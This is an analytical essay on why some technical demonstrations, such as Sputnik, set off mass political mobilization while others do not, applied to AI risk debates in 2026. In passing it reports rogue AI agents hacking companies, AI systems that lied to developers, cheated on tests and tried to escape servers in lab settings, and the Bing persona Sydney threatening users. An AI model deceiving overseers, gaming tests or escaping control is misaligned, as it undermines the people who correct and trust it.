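# When Technical Demonstrations Trigger Mass Political Mobilization, and What This Means for AI

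## What counts as a demonstration and what counts as mobilization

When scientists and engineers show that something many people had thought impossible can be done, they sometimes set off years of political conflict. Other demonstrations, no less important technically, pass almost without comment. The clearest contrast is from 1957. In August the Soviet Union flew its first intercontinental missile and announced the success, but most Americans paid little attention. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and Americans argued about the consequences for years.

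The missile mattered more militarily, since it could carry a warhead and Sputnik could do little more than transmit radio beeps. So technical importance alone can't explain the difference. The same puzzle comes up with recombinant DNA (the joining of genes from different organisms) in the 1970s, the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997 and ChatGPT in 2022. Comparing such cases requires clear definitions, because people use "demonstration", "warning" and "public outcry" to mean different things.

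### Demonstrations, accidents, forecasts and warnings

A demonstration is an event that shows that something is technically possible, rather than just arguing that it is. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, doubters with a radio could listen to the satellite themselves. In AI, the nearest equivalent is often a capability disclosure, a deliberate announcement by a developer, evaluator or government of what a system can do. A disclosure may include a demonstration, as when a developer lets anyone try the system, or it may only report test scores that outsiders have to take on trust.

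An accident differs from a demonstration because nobody intends it, and it can expose a danger without showing that the technology can do anything new. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, includes both kinds of event and grades the harm each caused. Dolly's grade is "none". The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did harm too small to measure. The list also includes the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. That pandemic killed millions, but the list records no significant policy change in this case, surely partly because it is uncertain whether a laboratory was involved at all. The grades come from one researcher, Jeffrey Heninger, who says he did not read every source thoroughly. Small errors would matter little, though, because the differences in harm are so large. The events that did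 more harm did not always have greater consequences for policy.

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported forecasts by AI researchers that put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Until the outcome is known, the listener can only rely on the forecaster.

An expert warning carries the standing of the person who gives it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had been saying much the same for years. The difference this time was who said it and who agreed. Axios reported that the warning became far more explosive once Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's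 Alignment Science team, backed it in public. No AI system did anything new that day. One of the year's biggest bursts of attention to AI risk therefore centred on an expert warning, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about how people respond to demonstrations.

Real episodes mix these categories. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, traced the same month's surge of interest partly to the extinction warnings and partly to news stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies. Such a break-in is an accident because nobody ordered it, but it is also an unplanned demonstration because it shows what the agents can do. In a month like that, it is hard to tell whether the warnings, the accident or the demonstration moved people.

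"Warning shot" is the most troublesome term. Under one definition that AI Impacts quotes, only a global catastrophe qualifies, so large-scale harm must already have happened. In the looser and more common sense, a warning shot is any event, whether an accident or a demonstration, that shows a larger future danger before that danger arrives. A "fire alarm" is different because it creates common knowledge that acting is now due and socially acceptable, regardless of harm. In the looser sense, calling an event a warning shot already implies a judgment that it shows a larger danger, so an engineer who thinks the fault was trivial and has already fixed it won't consider it one.

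### Five levels of reaction

"The public reacted" can mean that people read about an event or that they brought down a government over it. This section separates five levels of reaction, each with something that can be counted.

| Level | What it records | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Whether people notice | News stories or web searches per week |
| Opinion | What people think when a pollster asks | Share giving a particular answer to a fixed question |
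| Salience | How people rank the issue against others | Share naming it as the country's most important problem |
| Collective action | What people do together | Numbers who turn out, join or strike |
| Policy | What the state changes | Laws, budgets and new agencies |

Attention is the easiest response to measure but the weakest evidence of mobilization. Coxon's post had over 110 million views on X when Axios wrote about it on 9 September, and over 150 million by the next day, according to Forlini (2026). X can count one reader several times, so these figures are not counts of people. The post also didn't tell readers what to do, and Forlini complained that posts like it leave the public anxious and without a next step.

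The best series on American opinion of AI comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which most recently surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It has asked about this since 2021, so results can be compared across years. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023 as ChatGPT spread, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew's heading for the series, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, is true but hides this jump and plateau. Models became much more capable over the three years after the jump, but the share did not visibly change through June 2026. The survey predates the September warnings, so it cannot show their effect.

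Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, as distinct from their opinions about it. The standard American measure is an open question from the polling firm Gallup, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). People answer in their own words, and Gallup then sorts the answers into groups, as *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (Axios, 2026) describes for the worldwide version. In autumn 2026, 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers and technology, compared with 26% for government and 17% for the cost of living (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*).

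That 1% needs two qualifications. Open questions produce low numbers for nearly every issue. In the worldwide survey, even the economy, the most common answer, had a median of only 23% across countries. The sorting may also hide some worry about AI, since a person who fears losing a job to a chatbot could easily be counted under unemployment. Pollsters can instead ask people to rate each issue separately. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, used that method for Pew and found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. This method produces high numbers because a voter can call every issue very important. Yet even when pollsters ask voters directly about their concerns, AI ranks well down the list. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns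 Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) covered the day before the November elections, the economy and living costs ranked far ahead of AI.

Participation in collective action is hard to count. On 28 February 2026, several groups marched through London to demand a pause in advanced AI development. One of the organisers, PauseAI (2026), reported more than 300 marchers. A volunteer writing in *March Against the Machines* (2026), published by Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate protest group that supported the march, recalled "thousands". Both sources favoured the cause, and organisers normally have an incentive to overstate turnout, so the lower figure is more credible.

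Later counts are less contentious. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported that about 1,000 people marched in London on 21 November, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put a second march on 5 December in the hundreds. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days of the September warnings, whereas its first protest, in 2023, had two participants. Signing up takes much less effort than marching, so sign-ups and marchers should never be counted together.

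Policy changes are the best-documented outcome, but their causes are the hardest to establish. Some links look solid. AI Impacts connects the National Research Act of 1974 to the 1972 press reports that doctors in the Tuskegee study had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and to an earlier scandal at the Willowbrook school. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, by contrast, reinforced changes that were already under way, though people often credit it with the strict regulation of American nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975, and utilities had cancelled many planned plants before the accident.

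### How the levels come apart

The five levels often don't follow in sequence, with attention turning into opinion, opinion into salience and so on up to law. Nine days after Coxon's post, which by then had more than 150 million views, a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a large technology conference in San Francisco drew about two dozen people, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). Concern about AI had by then been the majority answer in Pew's polls for three years, but the issue was still not a priority for voters.

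Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, show the opposite combination. Hardly anyone names technology as the country's main problem, but a poll cited by EconoTimes found 72% against having an AI data centre in their own community. Fortune (2026) reported 833 active local opposition groups across 49 states, up from 396. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), from a firm that tracks these disputes, reported that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. State bills followed this local opposition.

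Other causes probably explain some of that total. In one case in Fortune's report, the developer blamed changes to zoning rules, although protests and petitions had come first. Even if many such cases are excluded, this is far more collective action than the marches for a pause have produced. But it has little to do with technical demonstrations. The residents objected to water use, air quality and higher electricity bills, and would presumably have objected to the same building if the models inside it were useless. A count of "protests about AI" that combines them with the London marchers would badly mislead anyone studying the effects of capability announcements.

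Policy can also change when little happens at the lower levels. Biologists' worries about recombinant DNA led to federal guidelines in 1976, though hardly anyone marched.

### Who reacts, and in which direction

Mass mobilization means large numbers of ordinary people taking political action, such as marching, striking, petitioning, joining or voting on the issue. An elite response is action by officials, legislators, experts or companies, and it can happen without mobilization. The two are easy to confuse because newspapers report both as "uproar". Among the people who answered Coxon, The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* highlighted senior scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI, who supported him, and a Pentagon official, who dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". These were elite responses because they came from experts and an official, not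 ordinary members of the public.

Signatures need to be classified with the same care. In October 2025 more than 2,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Daily Beast led its coverage with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon. The statement carried weight because of who signed it, so it belongs under elite response even though it has the form of a petition.

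There is no agreed threshold for a mass protest, but the AI marches of 2026 were clearly too small to count as one. A thousand people is about one Londoner in nine thousand. Police estimated that 750,000 people joined the 2003 London march against the Iraq war.

Responses to a demonstration differ in direction as well as size. A race response calls for more or faster development of the technology shown, and a restraint response calls for limits on it. Sputnik is the standard example of a race response, and "Sputnik moment" has become the general term for an event that convinces a country it must catch up with a rival. Recombinant DNA and Dolly brought calls for restraint. Governments can supply most of a race response through their budgets, with little need for crowds, which is one reason to look for it in different places than a restraint response.

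Demonstration and mobilization can be hard to separate. In July 2026, marchers in San Francisco asked the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. The condition was meant to answer the usual objection that whoever stops first loses. Sloan (2026), who describes the march in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, joined because the demand was precise and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

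In *Trump and AI*, an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, 76% prioritized safety in AI and 12% prioritized innovation. Republicans split 73% to 18%. But the survey took place a week after the Coxon affair began, and the question didn't mention China or any other competitor. Race responses usually start when a rival gets ahead, so the result doesn't show how the same voters would answer just after a foreign breakthrough.

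### The kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on why some demonstrations move people. Theories of protest and policymaking propose mechanisms, but a plausible mechanism may not have operated in a given case. Case histories can show who acted in a single event, in what order and for what stated reasons. Comparisons across many events can show which features tend to accompany a large reaction, but only if the sample includes events that drew little reaction. The AI Impacts list can't support this comparison alone because it consists mostly of events that activists had used or that policy had followed. Polls and protest counts measure the size and timing of a reaction but rarely show its cause. Experiments can establish cause because researchers randomly assign who sees which message, but they usually measure answers on a screen a few minutes later.

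## Theories of why some events move people to act

Scholars who study protest and policymaking disagree about how much events themselves cause people to act. One view is that an event frightens or outrages people, and they act because of it. The other is that frightened and outraged people are always around, and whether they act depends on whether anybody has the money, contacts and plans to mobilize them. On the first view, a historian of Sputnik should study the satellite and how Americans learned of it, while on the second, the historian should focus on what American generals, senators and scientists already wanted in September 1957, the month before the launch.

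### Openings for people with a plan

Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known account of how issues reach government, based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. It describes three "streams" that run through government more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials might come to worry about. A bad statistic, a crisis or complaints about an existing programme can draw attention to one of them. In the policy stream, specialists draft and argue over proposals, often for years and often before there is a problem to attach them to. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and pressure from organized interests.

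A policy window is an occasional, short period when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon thought that windows mostly come to nothing without "policy entrepreneurs", people who spend time, energy and money on a favourite proposal and then present it as the answer to the new problem. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* stresses that windows close soon, so policy entrepreneurs have to act quickly.

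A technical demonstration mainly affects the problem stream. It can make officials see a problem, but it doesn't supply a proposal for solving it. Kingdon's account therefore implies that the law that follows will be whichever suitable proposal somebody had ready, which could as easily be a crash programme as a ban. He also found that dramatic events rarely put a subject on the agenda by themselves, and mostly strengthened a worry that some people already had.

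The framework's popularity is weak evidence that it is right. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 that set out to apply it. They also report the complaint that researchers use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions. A loose definition of "window" makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone who knows that a law passed can look back and find a window.

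Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, asked why some crises change policy when others don't. His *After Disaster* (1997) compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or points to greater harm to come, usually to a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn of at the same time. Normally an industry that benefits from present policy hears of a problem early and can play it down before outsiders organize. When everyone finds out at once, the industry loses its head start, and groups that already wanted change can use the event to recruit members and argue that existing policy has failed.

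So an event's effect depends on whether people are already organized around the issue. Hurricanes lacked the kind of organized public that oil spills had, and Congress mostly responded to them with relief money. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups were already organized and Congress had been arguing about oil-spill law for more than a decade. AI Impacts lists the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers, as the result. This variation seems to be general. According to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields.

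A demonstration can meet Birkland's definition without hurting anyone, because revealing a possible future harm is enough. But a planned capability disclosure will usually fail the definition's simultaneity requirement. The developer has known about the result for weeks or months, picks the date and writes the first explanation. An unplanned demonstration, such as AI agents breaking into a company's computers, gives the developer much less time to prepare.

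### How long attention lasts

Interest fades even after an ideal focusing event. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described five stages of public attention to a domestic problem. At first only experts or interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event sets off "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which people are both frightened and confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. In the third stage they gradually realize that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices from people who benefit from the present arrangement. Interest then declines because some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored. Finally the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

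Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to affect a minority directly, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to have lost or never had any intrinsic excitement. An AI capability could fit this description, since many people find the tools useful, most haven't been hurt by them, and impressive demonstrations become less exciting with repetition.

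Downs offered only his impressions, without data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the American federal government set up, replaced or abolished an organization. It sorted these events by policy area and found a clear peak decade in almost every area. For example, two-thirds of the activity on the environment took place from 1970 to 1982. The peaks came during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

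Their most useful finding is that organizational activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, in the areas where they could make the comparison. Some of that increase is probably the general growth of the federal government, and reorganizing an agency doesn't necessarily change what it does. Still, the result supports Downs's passing remark that the institutions people create during the burst of interest almost always outlast it. If so, the lasting effect of a demonstration depends heavily on what people set up in the months when the public cares.

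The jump and plateau in Pew's polls on AI fit Downs's theory less well. But his theory is about attention, and people can still hold a worried opinion about an issue long after they stop thinking about it.

### Outrage and organization

Sociologists have debated the same question about protest. In 1977, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that protest depends on organization, a view that became known as resource mobilization theory. They built on a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. If a protest succeeds, everyone who wanted the change gets it, including those who stayed at home. Each person therefore has a reason to let others do the protesting, and a widely shared grievance may not lead to any action.

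McCarthy and Zald argue that resources get people past this problem. Somebody has to pay staff, book halls, print leaflets, know reporters and keep lists of names. In their view, every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, so differences in discontent explain little about when movements appear. Organizers can even create or sharpen a grievance. Their theory predicts that a frightening technical demonstration will produce almost no collective action where nobody has built an organization, while a fairly minor one can produce a lot where somebody has.

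After studying the communities around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Edward Walsh argued in 1981 that researchers should treat grievances as something that varies, rather than as a constant they can leave out. He didn't deny that resources also matter. Some grievances build up slowly, and people learn to live with them. Others are "suddenly imposed" when an identifiable company disrupts the lives of many neighbours on a particular day. The neighbours then have something to talk about and someone to blame, and people who had never protested begin to.

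If Walsh is right, most technical demonstrations should produce little protest, because few of them impose anything on anyone. Fights over data centres fit his pattern much better than any model release, because residents learn that a named developer wants to build on a known site near their homes.

In a 1995 study of how animal-rights and anti-nuclear protesters had joined their movements, James Jasper and Jane Poulsen gave events a larger role than had earlier research, which stressed that people join because a friend asks them. They found that friends and existing groups mattered a great deal for the anti-nuclear protesters, but many animal-rights activists had joined as strangers after seeing or reading something that appalled them. They used the term "moral shock" for an event or piece of information that outrages people enough to join a cause without being recruited through someone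 they know.

Moral shock theory is the most favourable to the idea that a single demonstration can start a movement. But the animal-rights shocks often came from leaflets and photographs that activists had chosen for their effect and handed to passers-by, so an organization had done much of the work before any stranger felt outraged. It also helps to have someone to blame, and a picture of a laboratory animal in pain suggests a culprit immediately, while a graph of AI test scores doesn't.

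### Dread, novelty and the people who pass on the news

Some technologies frighten people more than others that kill just as many. To find out why, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate dozens of hazards on scales such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether scientists understand the risk and whether an accident could kill many people at once. Many of the ratings were strongly correlated, and in *Perception of Risk* (1987) he reduced most of the variation to two dimensions. "Dread" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. "Unknown" covers hazards that are new, can't be observed, aren't understood by science or cause harm only after a delay.

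Laypeople wanted stricter regulation of the hazards that scored high on dread, while experts' judgments of risk followed expected deaths much more closely. Slovic also argued that people read an accident as a signal. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little wider disturbance because people understand trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause far more because people take it as a sign of worse to come.

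By the same reasoning, a harmless demonstration can alarm people if the technology is strange enough and the imagined consequences are bad enough. The theory is much weaker at predicting what people do next, because people who rate a risk as high may not protest against it. It also doesn't specify what they are afraid of. If people dread a rival having the technology more than they dread the technology itself, their fear will lead to a race to get it.

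*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), which Slovic wrote with Roger Kasperson and others, describes how news of an event passes through "stations" such as scientists, reporters, government agencies, activist groups and friends. Each station selects parts of the news, strengthens or weakens them and adds an interpretation. People respond to the version that reaches them, and their responses ripple beyond the event itself, as when customers avoid a whole industry, insurers raise prices and legislators hold hearings. Stations can also make a risk seem smaller. Radon gas in homes, for example, causes many lung cancers but little public concern.

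Kasperson and colleagues thought four features of information affect how the public responds: how much there is, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolizes to the audience. The effect of dispute is the hardest to predict. A public quarrel between scientists keeps a story in the news and makes people doubt that anyone is in control, but it also gives officials a reason to wait.

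The term "amplification" is a weakness of the social amplification of risk framework because it implies that a risk has a true size, which society then enlarges or shrinks. This makes some sense for radon, where epidemiologists can estimate deaths, but much less for a demonstration of something new. When experts disagree widely about what a capability will lead to, nobody can say whether the public is overreacting or underreacting.

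### Fire alarms

People who worry about advanced AI have their own version of this debate, which starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reported it, even when they had begun to cough. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10% of the time.

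In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, drew on the experiment to argue that people sit still in the smoke because each tries to look calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, since most alarms are false. Yet people leave when the bell rings because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire, knows that the others know, and can leave without looking foolish.

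Yudkowsky argued that nothing will play this role for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area. He expected signs to appear but thought each would be open to dispute, because people who haven't decided beforehand what would surprise them can explain away almost anything. He once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.

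Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, replied that real fire alarms don't work like this either. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She doubts that anyone is waiting for an alarm. In her view, evidence usually accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it.

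The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 offers some support to each of these theories. Evan Hubinger's endorsement seems to fit Yudkowsky's mechanism, in which people react once it becomes respectable to do so. The years of similar warnings beforehand are closer to Grace's account. Any common knowledge the episode created was not enough to produce a large street protest.

### Is a warning shot something anyone can observe?

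The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a more radical objection in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition causes no disaster, so anyone who wants to dismiss it can. In Gwern's view, promising to take a risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore circular, because people call an event a warning shot only if it has convinced them.

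Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were funny because Sydney plainly couldn't carry them out. An early sign of a dangerous tendency will nearly always come from a system too weak to do harm, so it will look incompetent or even endearing, and people then get used to the tendency. Gwern compares this with industrial accidents, where investigators routinely find a string of earlier faults that staff ignored because nothing bad had followed. Some people similarly take Cold War near misses as proof that the safeguards held, while others take them as proof of how close nuclear war came.

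Some evidence supports Gwern's view. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about superintelligence, lists AI systems that had lied to their developers, cheated on tests and tried to escape from servers in laboratory settings. It describes the world's response as "a collective shrug".

A commenter in the forum discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposed designing demonstrations early and getting politicians or military officers to agree that, if one succeeded, something would have to be done. In theory, this would settle a demonstration's meaning in advance. But officials might not keep such a promise, because they could still dispute whether the demonstration had met the agreed terms.

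Another reply is that people will still argue after an incident, but the incident changes the argument. The forum essay *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are bad at acting on abstract forecasts, so a concrete incident helps because they can then be asked to respond to a demonstrated failure. This seems right but incomplete. Gwern's objection applies much more strongly to disputes about what an event means than to disputes about whether it happened. In 1957, few people could deny that Sputnik was overhead, even if they disagreed about its importance.

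The best answer for research purposes is to stop asking whether something "was a warning shot" and to ask about features that one can check separately. A framework from 2026, by supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development who argue against waiting for such shots, goes most of the way. It asks eight things of a possible event:

- Is it likely to happen at all?
- Is it timely, coming early enough for people to react?
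- Is it visceral, so that it makes an impression?
- Is it sudden, so that society experiences a single moment?
- Is it unexpected to the audience that needs to change its mind?
- Will people attribute it to AI?
- Will it cause a backlash against AI development?
- Is a well-formed policy response available, with people in a position to push it?

The framework's examples show how a terrible event can fail to mobilize people. A pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never establish that AI had played a part. Governments might also conclude that they needed more AI to develop vaccines and monitor outbreaks. Impressive military uses of AI would probably make rivals want the same weapons.

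An event's technical difficulty has little effect on whether it moves people to act. In 2015 hackers used a sophisticated attack to cut the electricity of about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside security circles. In 2021 criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. As with the Soviet missile and Sputnik, people reacted to the event they could see.

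Backlash doesn't belong with the other items on the list because it is itself a reaction, so using it to predict a reaction brings back the circular reasoning that Gwern complained about. It would be more useful to know what causes a backlash rather than a rush to build more, but the framework explains less about that.

### Event or organization?

These theories seem to disagree partly because they explain different kinds of reaction. Slovic's dimensions explain opinion, Downs's cycle explains attention, and Kingdon and Birkland explain policy, so these accounts can all be true.

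Theories of collective action disagree about how much protest depends on existing organizations. McCarthy and Zald would expect the groups that existed before an event to predict the protest after it. Walsh, and Jasper and Poulsen, would expect some events to bring out people whom no group had reached. Organizations usually grow slowly, so they can't easily explain why protest comes in sudden bursts. But events alone can't explain why an oil spill led to a law that Congress had failed to pass for years, while repeated hurricanes led mainly to disaster relief.

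*If Anyone Builds It* leans towards preparation as the explanation and offers two cases. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. After COVID-19, governments didn't ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. The Iraq case is good evidence that people with a plan can use an event to carry it out. The COVID case supports the argument less well. Biosecurity experts had been worried for years, and a ban would have required fairly little sacrifice, so a feature of the event itself, doubt about the pandemic's origin, probably did more to prevent a ban than any lack of preparation.

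I read the theories as suggesting that organization mostly determines whether a reaction lasts and what people demand, while the event determines when the reaction comes and how many new people it reaches. This is a guess, and testing it fairly requires scoring each case on both organization and the event. Researchers should score the eight features below, which come from these theories, using only what people knew and had in place when the event occurred. If they start from the size of the reaction, they are likely to find the features they expect. Some features may make mobilization more likely and others less likely, and division among experts could plausibly do either.

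1. Suddenness: most people learn of the event within a few days, without a long public build-up.
2. Visibility to non-experts: an ordinary person can see, hear or try the thing without taking a specialist's word for it.
3. Personal stake: people can name something of their own, such as their job, health or safety, that the event seems to threaten.
4. Clear attribution: few people dispute which technology was responsible.
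5. An identifiable opponent: there is a particular company, government or group to blame or to beat.
6. Prior organization: groups with members, money or access to officials were working on the issue before the event.
7. A ready remedy: somebody had already worked out a specific law, budget or demand that fits the event.
8. Division among experts: recognized specialists disagree in public about what the event means or what to do about it.

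## Case history: Sputnik, 1957

Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the US government had created NASA and begun paying for science teaching. The usual story is that frightened Americans demanded that the government catch up with the Soviet Union, but it is much less certain that the public was frightened or demanded much.

### From the launch to the new laws

The Soviet Union and the United States had both publicly promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme on the Earth that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Four days before Sputnik's launch, a Soviet scientist told a conference in Washington that the first satellite was imminent, but he avoided questions about the date.

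The news broke on the evening of Friday 4 October. NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, a chapter from a history of the American satellite project Vanguard, describes how a *New York Times* reporter took a phone call at a Soviet embassy party, and an American scientist then clapped for silence and congratulated the hosts. The Soviet satellite weighed 184 pounds, while the one Vanguard planned to launch first weighed about four.

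On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed about half a ton and carried a dog, Laika. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, the outcry in the American press over the first Sputnik convinced the Soviet side to go ahead with the second.

A third blow followed President Eisenhower's attempt to offer good news. On 9 October the White House announced that Vanguard planned to launch a test vehicle carrying a small satellite in December. Vanguard's director had just told Eisenhower that the complete rocket had never flown and that reaching orbit would be a bonus. The statement promised only a launch, but newspapers took it as a promise to reach orbit, and reporters and sightseers filled the hotels around Cape Canaveral. On 6 December, with television cameras running, the rocket rose about four feet, fell back and exploded. The satellite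 landed clear of the fire, still transmitting. Soviet delegates at the United Nations asked the Americans whether they would like help under the Soviet aid programme for backward nations.

The Army then put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958. This eased the pressure on Eisenhower but didn't end it. On 4 February he asked his science advisers to plan a civilian space agency, and on 29 July he signed the law that created it. NASA opened on 1 October 1958 with about 8,000 employees and a budget of $100 million a year, both inherited from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body founded in 1915.

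The National Defense Education Act became law on 2 September 1958. According to WVIA (2007), it provided more than a billion dollars for the new science teaching. By 1959 Congress had also roughly tripled the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research. By comparison, Congress had authorized $34.2 million to finish Vanguard, which the Defense Secretary's emergency fund had supported for almost two years until then.

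### Did Americans panic?

Many accounts say Americans reacted to Sputnik with fear or panic. The NASA historian Roger Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, wrote that only the word "hysteria" begins to capture the mood of 5 October, and compared the effect on public opinion to Pearl Harbor. The Eisenhower Library's website says Americans reacted with a great deal of fear. The Publishers Weekly review of the historian Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* describes a panicky response that affected American life for a long time.

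On 17 October the United States Information Agency, whose job was to influence opinion abroad, finished an informal report on reactions to Sputnik. According to NASA's summary, the agency found near-hysteria in the United States, which was making friendly countries more anxious.

Reports from the first days are much calmer. New York's planetarium received many calls, but nearly all came from amateur astronomers and radio operators who wanted to track the satellite. The city's police headquarters got no calls about it. A *Newsweek* correspondent in Boston found "massive indifference", and another in Denver noticed that people were talking more about football and the flu. The Vanguard history claims that a nearly universal furor replaced this mood within a week, but most of the people it quotes on the furor are politicians, officials, scientists and journalists.

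The best evidence about everybody else comes from polls. Donald Michael, a social psychologist who had advised the government on attitudes to science policy, reviewed them at a seminar in October 1958. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records his remarks, and he returned to the subject in a 1960 article for *Public Opinion Quarterly*.

| Poll | What people answered |
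|---|---|
| Gallup, Washington and Chicago | 50% called Sputnik a blow to American prestige; 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance |
| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days |
| Opinion Research Corporation | 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, 46% that it was at least level |
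| Sidney Hollander Associates, Baltimore | 54% could not explain how the Russians had done it; 25% said they tried harder |

Some months before the launch, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center happened to carry out a national survey on science and the news media. The sample was 1,919 adults (Withey and Davis 1984, *News Media Study, 1957*), and about half had never heard of an earth satellite. Within a month of the launch, fewer than one American in ten still had not heard of one, an extraordinary spread of awareness for a scientific subject.

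Awareness didn't bring much understanding. In Baltimore only about 17% of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and this changed little after Sputnik despite the explanations in newspapers and magazines. The University of Michigan Survey Research Center ran a follow-up survey, documented in *Survey of Consumer Attitudes and Behavior, Spring 1958* (1992), that asked about media habits, scientists, satellites and how Russian science compared with American. The researchers found that people who had taken science courses or gone to college were much more likely to understand why anyone would launch a satellite. They thought satellite news was unlikely to change the public's attitude to science, which was favourable and rather simple. These surveys are better evidence of what people knew than of what they feared.

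Michael concluded that any trauma was in Washington, where officials had judged the public mood from newspapers full of Sputnik coverage. The *New York Times* announced the launch under a three-row headline and mentioned Sputnik in 279 articles over the first 26 days. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* gave the launch a short item on page three, and Michael thought most Americans' reaction was closer to the *Sentinel*'s. Two months later, only about 4% of Americans had seen either Sputnik in the sky.

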